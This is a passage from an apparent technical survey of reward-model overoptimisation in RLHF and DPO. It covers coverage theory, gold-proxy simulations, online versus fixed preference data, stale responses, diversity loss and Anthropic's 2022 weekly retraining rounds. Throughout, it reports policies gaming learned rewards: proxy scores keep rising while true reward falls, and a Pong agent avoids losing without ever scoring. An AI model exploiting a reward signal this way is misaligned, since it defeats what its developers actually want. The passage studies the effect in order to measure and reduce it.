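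They prove that offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy under consideration can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as $\pi_0$ to generate any response. Their counterexample has three responses, of which $\pi_0$ generates only the first two. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by 0.1. The policy then generates each of them only $e^{-1}\approx37\%$ as often as it should, and the remaining 63% of its probability goes to the third response. The policy still predicts every comparison in the dataset perfectly because both rewards are wrong by the same amount.

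The KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is infinite in this example. Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but even if $\pi_0$ gives the third response probability $e^{-200}$, the KL penalty still exceeds 12 points of reward. DPO's loss doesn't reflect this penalty because it only involves responses in the dataset. RLHF samples from the current policy, so the penalty applies to the responses the model generates.

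If the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most $2R'/\beta$, and $\pi_0$ needs to cover only policies within that bound. This requirement is weaker but can still be severe. For $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy may produce a response up to $e^{20}\approx485$ million times as often as $\pi_0$ does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that error can still increase exponentially when the divergence is bounded.

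Their coverage coefficient compares the probabilities of individual responses and stays fixed during training. Kim and colleagues' coefficient compares variation in features, so it can be small even if some responses never appear in the data, and it changes when people label a new batch. Shared features also matter in Song and colleagues' simulations. When 100 responses shared 16 features and the data compared only 50 of them, DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When every response had its own independent reward, DPO also raised the probability of unseen responses, but the data contained no information about which of them were good.

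Song and colleagues turn the theory into a method, HyPO, which trains on a fixed preference dataset with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on the current policy's responses, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still below published results for PPO. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, an effect their coverage argument doesn't capture.

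## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons, because nobody can observe how much people would value every response. Researchers instead simulate the raters with a large "gold" reward model. They treat its scores as the true reward and use it to label the comparisons. They then fit a smaller proxy reward model to those labels, train the policy against the proxy, and score the policy's responses with both models. This lets them see when the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

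### One batch of comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design for language models. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Each proxy learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised against it with PPO or by keeping the best of $n$ samples. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, the gain in gold reward followed

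$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and a larger $b$ means faster overoptimisation. Under best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Under PPO, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and loses the whole gain about 2.7 times as far out, or at 7.4 times the KL divergence.

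Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty only acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from $\pi_0$. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

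Random error in the proxy would not cause the fall in gold reward. If the gold reward and the error were independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of every proxy gain would also be a gain in gold reward, so the gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, a problem that fresh comparisons should address.

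They also predicted what repeated rounds would do. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new proxy for each step and the same $a$ and $b$ throughout. Each step then gains $\frac dk\big(a-b\log\frac dk\big)$, and the total is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

If every round stops at its peak, this formula implies that $k$ rounds gain $k$ times as much as one round. That is optimistic, because a better policy leaves less room for improvement. Gao and colleagues asked for experiments to check their assumptions.

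### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In every round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy from the same checkpoint as its predecessors and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with $\beta=0.0001$. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

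They varied three parts of the loop:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the proxy | All rounds pooled; latest round only; an equal share from each round, with the total held constant | Pooling did best, and equal shares slightly beat the latest round |
| Reward for the policy | Latest proxy; mean or minimum of all proxies; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
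| Policy at the start of a round | $\pi_0$; a blend of earlier weights; the last policy | $\pi_0$ was most robust, and the last policy failed to recover |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from $\pi_0$ kept a positive gold reward at such divergences under all three data schemes. Pooling's advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200.

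Pooling also supplies more data. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy has 4,000 comparisons and the others have 1,000 each, and Wolf and colleagues credit the larger dataset. A further run with 4,000 comparisons collected at once from $\pi_0$ would be needed to separate the benefit of more labels from that of fresher responses.

The runs that used only the latest round isolate the effect of fresh responses more cleanly. Their fourth proxy has as many labels as their first, and both train a policy starting from $\pi_0$, but the fourth was trained on responses from a later policy. It still prevented the collapse at high divergence. Fresh responses therefore helped without additional labels, although this configuration had only four seeds. The growing swings of the length example, where each reward model also saw only the latest data, did not prevent improvement here.

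At the smaller size, combining proxies worked poorly compared with pooling, possibly because each proxy learned from a different policy's responses, whereas the members of a conventional ensemble share one distribution. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum of the proxies both came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require every proxy to score every response during training, while averaging the proxies' weights leaves only one model to run.

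Each round's starting policy mattered more. With the same equal-share data, runs that restarted from $\pi_0$ improved every round. Runs that continued from the last policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness in the policy's responses after extended training. Blending the last policy's weights with the weights it had started from gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

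Dong and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the last model for three rounds without any loss. The two results are compatible if the harm comes from running each round past its peak. Wolf and colleagues likewise conclude that early stopping matters when a loop doesn't restart from $\pi_0$. Restarting also has a drawback, since each policy begins again at $\pi_0$ and can move only as far from it as one round of training takes it.

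For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four. The $k$-fold improvement implied by the formula did not appear. These results do not cleanly refute the formula, because the best runs restarted from $\pi_0$ and the runs that did not restart continued past their peaks.

### A mismatch that averages miss

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. Every 300 steps, the policy answered 2,000 held-out instructions and both models scored the answers. They rescaled each set of scores to mean zero and variance one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy,

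$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(r,r')]+\mathbb{E}[k(g,g')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)].$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the proxy scores, $g$ and $g'$ are draws from the gold scores, and $k(u,v)$ is near 1 for similar scores and near 0 for distant ones. The discrepancy is zero when the two distributions are identical.

In every round, the discrepancy first fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, most steeply in the first round. The rise began after the policy had come close to the distribution of responses the proxy was trained on, as expected from a stale reward model. In later rounds the mean proxy and gold scores were close, so the problem would have seemed nearly gone from the averages alone.

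The measure ignores which response received which score. If the gold scores were symmetric around their mean, a proxy that ranked every response in reverse order would have a discrepancy of zero. A low discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of a good proxy. Training on only the latest data gave a consistently low discrepancy in the fourth round but led to less gold reward than pooling.

The very weak KL penalty limits how far these results generalize. At $\beta=0.0001$, a divergence of 200 lowers the penalized reward by only 0.02 points. At $\beta=0.05$ it would lower it by 10 points, and few policies would diverge that far. The experiments show what retraining can repair when almost nothing else restrains the policy, but they are weaker evidence about loops with an ordinary penalty, where the first round might never collapse.

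### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model with the old ones. A pair's probability in the dataset is the product of four factors: the chance of the prompt, the chance of each response under the policy, and the chance that people choose the recorded winner. Only the two response probabilities change when the policy changes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$. Each old comparison therefore gets the weight

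$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)\,\pi_0(y^-|x)}.$$

The weighted loss on old pairs has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on new pairs from $\pi$. With unlimited data, minimising it gives the best available reward model for the current policy, even if no parameters match the true reward. Weighting also has the same weakness as training on only the latest data, so exact weights would lead to the same swings in the length example.

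With limited data, the weights vary widely. If the current policy is 10% more likely than $\pi_0$ to write each token in a pair of 50-token responses, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$, and a few such pairs can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a maximum weight of 13,800 would take about 190 million times as many comparisons. Weighting also cannot add information about responses that never appeared in the data.

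In a small test with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units, refitting the reward model with the full weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues reduced the variance by capping the weights at 10 and then raising them to the power 0.001. This removes almost all of the correction. A pair a trillion times likelier under the current policy than under $\pi_0$ counts 1.002 times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed, and a pair a trillion times less likely counts 0.97 times as much.

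The method nevertheless beat ordinary training in all six settings. The table gives the share of responses that an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred to the dataset's reference response. The RL baseline is PPO, except for the largest policy, where it is GRPO.

| Task and policy | DPO | RL baseline | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
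| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds, and its gain is large compared with the spread of two to three points between seeds. The win rate also rose with a different labeller, from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied and judged the preferences.

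Much of the gain comes from a simpler part of the method, which moves the reference of the KL penalty from $\pi_0$ to the latest policy at each new stage. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The moving reference accounts for about 8 of the 12 points gained with three stages. Ackermann and colleagues also tried PPO with a smaller $\beta$, which helped but did not match their method.

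The remaining 4 points may not come from the weights either. The ablations don't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, which is the natural control when the weights are so close to one. Varying the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The experiments support training in stages with a moving reference, but they provide little evidence about importance weighting for language models. They also don't compare the method with using freshly labelled responses, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of new labels it recovers.

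Creating preference labels from the policy's own responses worked less well. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented Lang and colleagues' method, which groups the responses by meaning and treats one from the largest group as the winner. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it won 57.1% of comparisons, fewer than PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds.

### Larger simulations from 2026

The 2026 simulations are mostly larger, but few retrain the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues do so in a small simulation where the true reward is a sharp peak in ten dimensions and the reward model is trained only on a buffer of 50 recent responses. With standard retraining, the policy first moves towards the peak and then drifts away.

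Their remedy adds a term to the reward that accounts for how a response would change the reward model. Training the reward model on an overrated response would lower its score, so the term lowers the score in advance. They tested two versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, with another Llama model of that size as the labeller. The version that uses the labeller while choosing responses beat standard retraining 440 to 256, with 121 ties. This is unsurprising, since standard retraining has no access to the labeller when it updates the policy. The version that estimates the correction from the two latest reward models won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

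For a single batch of comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the data-size experiments of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain is at most

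$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. With $p=1$, the data limit is $3.8s$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2s$ for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37%. The measured peaks of the gold reward grew about as slowly, even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

The bound assumes that the compared pairs are fixed in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Their construction uses about $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. If labels are noiseless and every response suits the prompt, an adaptive knockout tournament finds the best of $M+1$ responses with the same number of comparisons, which raises the expected reward in their model by about 40%. But the model leaves out generalisation, since a label provides no information about responses outside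 the comparisons.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, study training in which the policy generates new responses but the judge stays fixed. They used online DPO to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Language models of up to 14 billion parameters chose between each pair of new stories, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

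Higher test accuracy did not always mean a better policy, even within one training run of the judge. A reasoning judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final judge, with 82.3%. The test set contained only stories written by people, and none by the policy. Under reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters.

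The basic pattern also occurs with rewards that aren't learned from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models of up to 8 billion parameters on scores from written checklists. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

None of these larger studies repeats Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, so the evidence on pooling and restarting still comes from a policy with 410 million parameters.

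### Where a gold model differs from people

A gold model gives the same answer every time. Gao et al. and Ackermann et al. always record the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so one label is enough to show which response is better. If people followed the Bradley-Terry model and the responses were half a point apart, it would take about 40 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A round of 1,000 gold labels can therefore contain far more information than 1,000 human choices. People may also tire or change their standards between rounds, but a gold model stays fixed, so any new disagreement between it and the proxy must come from the responses.

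The gold model is also learned, and training can move the policy away from the responses on which the gold model is reliable. On stories by human writers, the gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with preferences inferred from Reddit votes 79% of the time, but in one configuration with a high gold rating, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. When a different large model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained with a direct-answer judge in only 42 of 80 cases. Part of what the simulation counts as true reward may thus be a bias shared by the gold judge and the proxies, which all came from the same model family.

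## Experiments comparing fresh responses with fixed datasets

The idea that a reward model needs fresh data is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward predictor on these choices while the agent trained against it, and they kept sending the labellers clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

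Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered, using a program instead of people to label the comparisons. One version collected all its comparisons at the start of training. It had as many labels as the full method (700 for each robot task and usually 5,500 for each game) but performed badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to endless rallies of the same repeated moves. The researchers explain that the agent's behaviour kept changing, so a reward predictor fitted to early clips captured only part of the true reward. This fits the Pong result, since an untrained player loses almost every point and its clips contain hardly any examples of scoring.

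Both versions used the same labeller and the same number of labels, so the timing of the comparisons is the likely cause. Few later experiments isolate the effect of timing as well. But the agents began with random behaviour, and no KL penalty kept them close to it. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible responses and usually stays closer to its starting behaviour, so the drift in RLHF should be milder.

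### Fresh responses with a stronger labeller

Guo and colleagues compared offline and online DPO for language models. Offline DPO trained on human preferences from existing datasets, while online DPO trained on the current model's responses, which a larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled at every step. Human raters then compared the best model from each method.

| Task | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Mean quality out of 5, online and offline |
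|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95, 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08, 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41, 3.57 |

The advantage was as large with other losses. On summaries, online training won 65% of comparisons against offline training when both used IPO, and 71% when both used SLiC, another loss that contrasts a winner with a loser. Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate, as judged by an AI model, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

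These results don't show how much of the gain came from fresh responses, because the labeller changed too. When Guo and colleagues used a labeller no larger than the policy, human raters gave the online model's summaries 3.41 and offline DPO's 3.46. Fresh responses with a weak labeller therefore worked about as well as older responses with human labels. Response length is a smaller concern. The online model wrote longer responses, which raters tend to favour, but it also scored higher than the other models at equal length.

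### Testing the explanations one at a time

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained online and offline policies from the same preference labels, which a gold model with 11 billion parameters assigned to four public datasets. They trained the offline policy directly on those labels with the IPO loss. For the online policy, they trained a preference model on the same labels, froze it, and used it to judge the policy's new responses. The online policy therefore had no extra information about the gold model's preferences. Yet at the same KL divergence from $\pi_0$ it generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets.

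Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policy does better because it trains on a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed dataset, although it had the same responses and labels as the online policy. Shuffling the pairs slightly did not hurt performance, and on one dataset, which came from a chatbot arena, even full shuffling reduced it only a little.

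Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the final online policy wrote both responses in each pair and the gold model labelled them. An offline policy trained on this dataset improved only slightly on $\pi_0$ and stayed far behind the online policy. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from $\pi_0$. They suggest this may be because such data are nearly on-policy when training starts. Another reason may be that comparing two good responses doesn't show that either is better than what $\pi_0$ usually writes.

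Accuracy at ranking responses did not explain the difference either. Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies did no better than chance, yet the online policies wrote better responses.

The order of the data matters less with some losses and larger models. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the better response of each pair instead of using IPO, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three datasets with larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters. A contrastive loss such as IPO may be more sensitive because it only sets the ratio between two responses' probabilities. If the current policy would write neither response, changing that ratio has little predictable effect on what it writes.

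Tang and colleagues also found that as training continued, the frozen preference model agreed with the gold model less and less often about the policy's newest pairs, and the online policies eventually overoptimised. Fresh responses still helped, but because they never updated the preference model, the experiment can't show what new labels would have added.

### Gains over several rounds

Kim and colleagues tested whether the gains continue from round to round, as their coverage theory predicts. On a summarization task, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with on-policy DPO for five rounds, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. Offline DPO made five passes over the first round's pairs. On average over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

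They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat, again with a fixed reward model as the labeller. The table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. The model scored 32.0% before training.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation, reference $\pi_0$ | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
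| REBEL, moving reference | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with corrected reward | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

By the third round, on-policy DPO led offline DPO by about four points. Some of this lead may come from extra labels. In the summarisation test, the on-policy version used five times as many labelled pairs as the offline one, which trained repeatedly on the same pairs. A fairer control would draw new pairs from $\pi_0$ in every round. SAIL's gains over offline DPO are also hard to attribute to fresh responses alone, since SAIL combines them with extra gradient terms.

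Kim and colleagues read REBEL's decline after round 3 as confirmation that a moving reference compounds the tilt. This evidence is weak because the decline is only 0.9 points, and Xie and colleagues found that the random seed alone can move win rates on such benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. REBEL's settings also fit the explanation poorly. Its $\beta$ rose from $10^{-6}$ in the first round to $10^{-2}$ in the third and stayed there. With exact updates, almost all of the tilt would have come from the first round, and rounds 4 and 5 together would have added only 0.02% to it.

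### When a fixed dataset works better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained several models with DPO for two rounds, taking the responses in each round either from UltraFeedback, a fixed public dataset, or from the current model. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of responses, so the labeller can't explain the differences in win rate. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

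| Data in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the fixed ones. Zephyr gained 0.4 times as much, and Phi-2 got worse. But after one round on fixed data, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 3.0 from more fixed data. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did better on fixed data from every starting point, though Pythia's length-corrected win rate never reached 3%.

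Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer ("preference injection") and later needs good ones ("preference fine-tuning"). To separate these properties from freshness, they trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3, which were better than the fixed ones but less varied. In the first round, these added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses. In a second round after fixed data, they added 8.6 points, while Zephyr's own added 12.5. Another model's responses therefore provided more than half of the on-policy advantage over fixed data in that round. Without the length correction, the two kinds of data did equally well, at about 37%.

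They also propose a test for choosing the data. For each prompt, the labeller compares a response from the current model with one from the fixed dataset, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. Zephyr's responses initially won 40% of these comparisons, Llama-3's 62% and Phi-2's 23%. With DPO, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though some of the differences were very small. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when the model's own responses won 58% of comparisons but fixed data led to a larger gain. With SLiC, it failed badly once, when it favoured on-policy data for a Llama-3 model that had trained on fixed data and the model's win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

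The test's success suggests a simpler explanation than two stages. It may only matter whether the fixed responses are better than those the model can write. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be in either stage, depending on the dataset and the labeller. The simpler explanation would reconcile their results with those of Tang and colleagues, who had fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on the responses in the fixed dataset, so that dataset contained little that $\pi_0$ couldn't already produce. It also agrees with the coverage theory, in which a model that rarely writes a good response learns little from comparing its own responses.

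### What the comparisons hold constant

An ideal comparison would change only the age of the responses. The table shows how close each design comes.

| Comparison | Same labeller? | Same number of labels? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None obvious |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | Other models wrote many of the fixed responses |
| Tang and colleagues, shuffled replay | Yes | Yes | Early training includes responses from later policies |
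| Kim and colleagues, summaries | Yes | No, five times as many on-policy | Offline training repeats its pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Same prompts | Quality and variety of the responses |

In all the language-model experiments, a fixed model labelled the fresh responses, so its errors stayed the same in every round. These experiments therefore test the value of fresh responses more than the value of asking people again. Wolf and colleagues' simulation comes closer to testing the value of asking again because it retrained the proxy on new gold labels in every round.

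### How old the responses can be

Even an online loop trains partly on old responses. In asynchronous training, one batch can mix responses from several earlier versions of the policy, according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026). *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) adds that finished responses become more outdated while they wait to be used in training.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how training on older responses affects preference training. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to write summaries, using a frozen reward model, and generated new responses only once every $N$ updates. With PPO, $N=2$ worked about as well as $N=1$, and larger values did progressively worse. All runs lay on the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so older data slowed training without worsening that trade-off.

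Online DPO was the most robust to older data and the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N=64$. With 256 updates in total, that setting generates new responses only four times, about 33,000 samples each time, similar to the schedule of published loops with a few large rounds. Larger policies were more robust to older data, but larger reward models made no difference. In a full asynchronous run, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster than a synchronous one and matched its final quality, as judged by GPT-4.

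These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues on one point. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a contrastive loss handled old data well and that fine-tuning on the better of two responses did not. Tang and colleagues found the reverse when they shuffled the data. An important difference between the tests is that delayed data always come from the recent past, whereas a shuffled dataset also contains responses that the current policy may be very unlikely to write because they come from much later policies.

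Some delay in refreshing responses may even help. In *Humanline* (2025), online DPO worked best with new responses every 32 updates, while sampling at every update was slower and gave worse results. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) go further, using a loss intended for large stores of old responses. Their tasks include preference tuning.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is more sensitive to old responses than DPO is. *GAC* (2026) reports that plain GRPO collapses when the responses come from a version of the model 32 updates old. With a correction to the gradient, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% at a lag of 16 updates, compared with 53.8% without lag. Huang and colleagues trace the instability to importance weights, a few of which become very large and dominate an update. DPO doesn't use these weights, which may be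 why it is less sensitive.

None of these experiments shows how long a reward model can go without new labels, because only the responses aged.

### Loss of diversity

A policy that keeps training on its own best responses may write less varied ones, which would make later comparisons less informative. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

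| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the diversity loss came before any preference training. How much more DPO removed depended on what was left, and on a few maths and coding tasks it slightly increased diversity. The vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so while the meanings converged, so measuring diversity by word choice would have been misleading. Lower diversity doesn't always mean a worse model. On creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

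KL divergence can also fail to reveal a loss of diversity. *ReCo* (2026) measured the entropy of a small maths model, or how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy fell to 0.04 under on-policy GRPO and to 0.16 under a reweighted version, although both versions had moved a similar KL distance. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds that GRPO and two other standard methods make a model's wording much less varied on reasoning tasks. For preference training, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a DPO model that uses few different words and favours some of them heavily. The paper's remedy is to choose training pairs for variety as well as quality.

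None of these measurements tracks how diversity changes across rounds of preference collection. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, on-policy DPO gained 7.9 points in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. The gains could have shrunk because the pairs became less varied, or because the policy was already close to the best its labeller's preferences allowed.

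## Evidence from human labelling and deployed models

The best-documented online RLHF loops with human labellers come from companies, which choose what to publish. A new model version usually differs from the last in its data, prompts and training method at once. Anthropic's early work is unusual because it includes a controlled test of fresh human comparisons.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic in 2022

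In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with it and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Preference models (their name for reward models) fitted to these choices were well calibrated on similar data, meaning that responses given a 70% chance of being preferred were preferred about 70% of the time. But accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Collecting new data from better models can fix only the shortage of good responses.

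They also split their comparisons in half, fitted a preference model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores for the policy agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward scored the policy higher than the other did. The two models may share some errors, so this test can miss part of the overoptimisation.

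To remedy this, they collected comparisons from the newest policies. For about five weeks, they asked crowdworkers to compare responses from the best policy they could train, and added the results to the existing data. Roughly once a week, they trained new preference models and new policies, without continuing from the previous policy. These rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to 44,000 from the starting model and 52,000 from a system that showed the best of several samples, usually 16. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

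The final preference model scored the online responses highest, the best-of-16 responses next and the starting model's responses lowest. The distribution had clearly shifted, but the scores are weak evidence of quality because the policies had been trained to score well on similar preference models. The same model predicted 74% of choices between the starting model's responses, 70% for the best-of-16 data and 67% for the online data. A perfect model would show the same decline if the typical reward gap between two responses shrank from 1.05 to 0.71, so the preference model may not have become worse at judging.

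Crowdworkers' choices between snapshots gave each one an Elo score, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. The scores rose substantially during training, though by less than the preference model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because, in training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had generated, whereas crowdworkers talked to the snapshots throughout. In a chat, each response becomes part of the next prompt, so a new policy changes the prompts too, even if users behave as before. Theory that treats every prompt as given omits this effect. The effect also brings back the case in which, as Mandal proved, even a mixture of policies may have no globally stable form.

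The online models clearly beat those trained on the earlier data, but they also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with the same settings and amount of data for both policies. One policy used 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 each from the starting model, the best-of-16 system and the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data.

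This is good evidence that comparisons between better responses are more useful than an equal number between worse ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of repeated rounds, because a third of the mixed data came from best-of-16 sampling, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The prompts also differed, and the raters may have too, since the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think the pool's quality probably improved.

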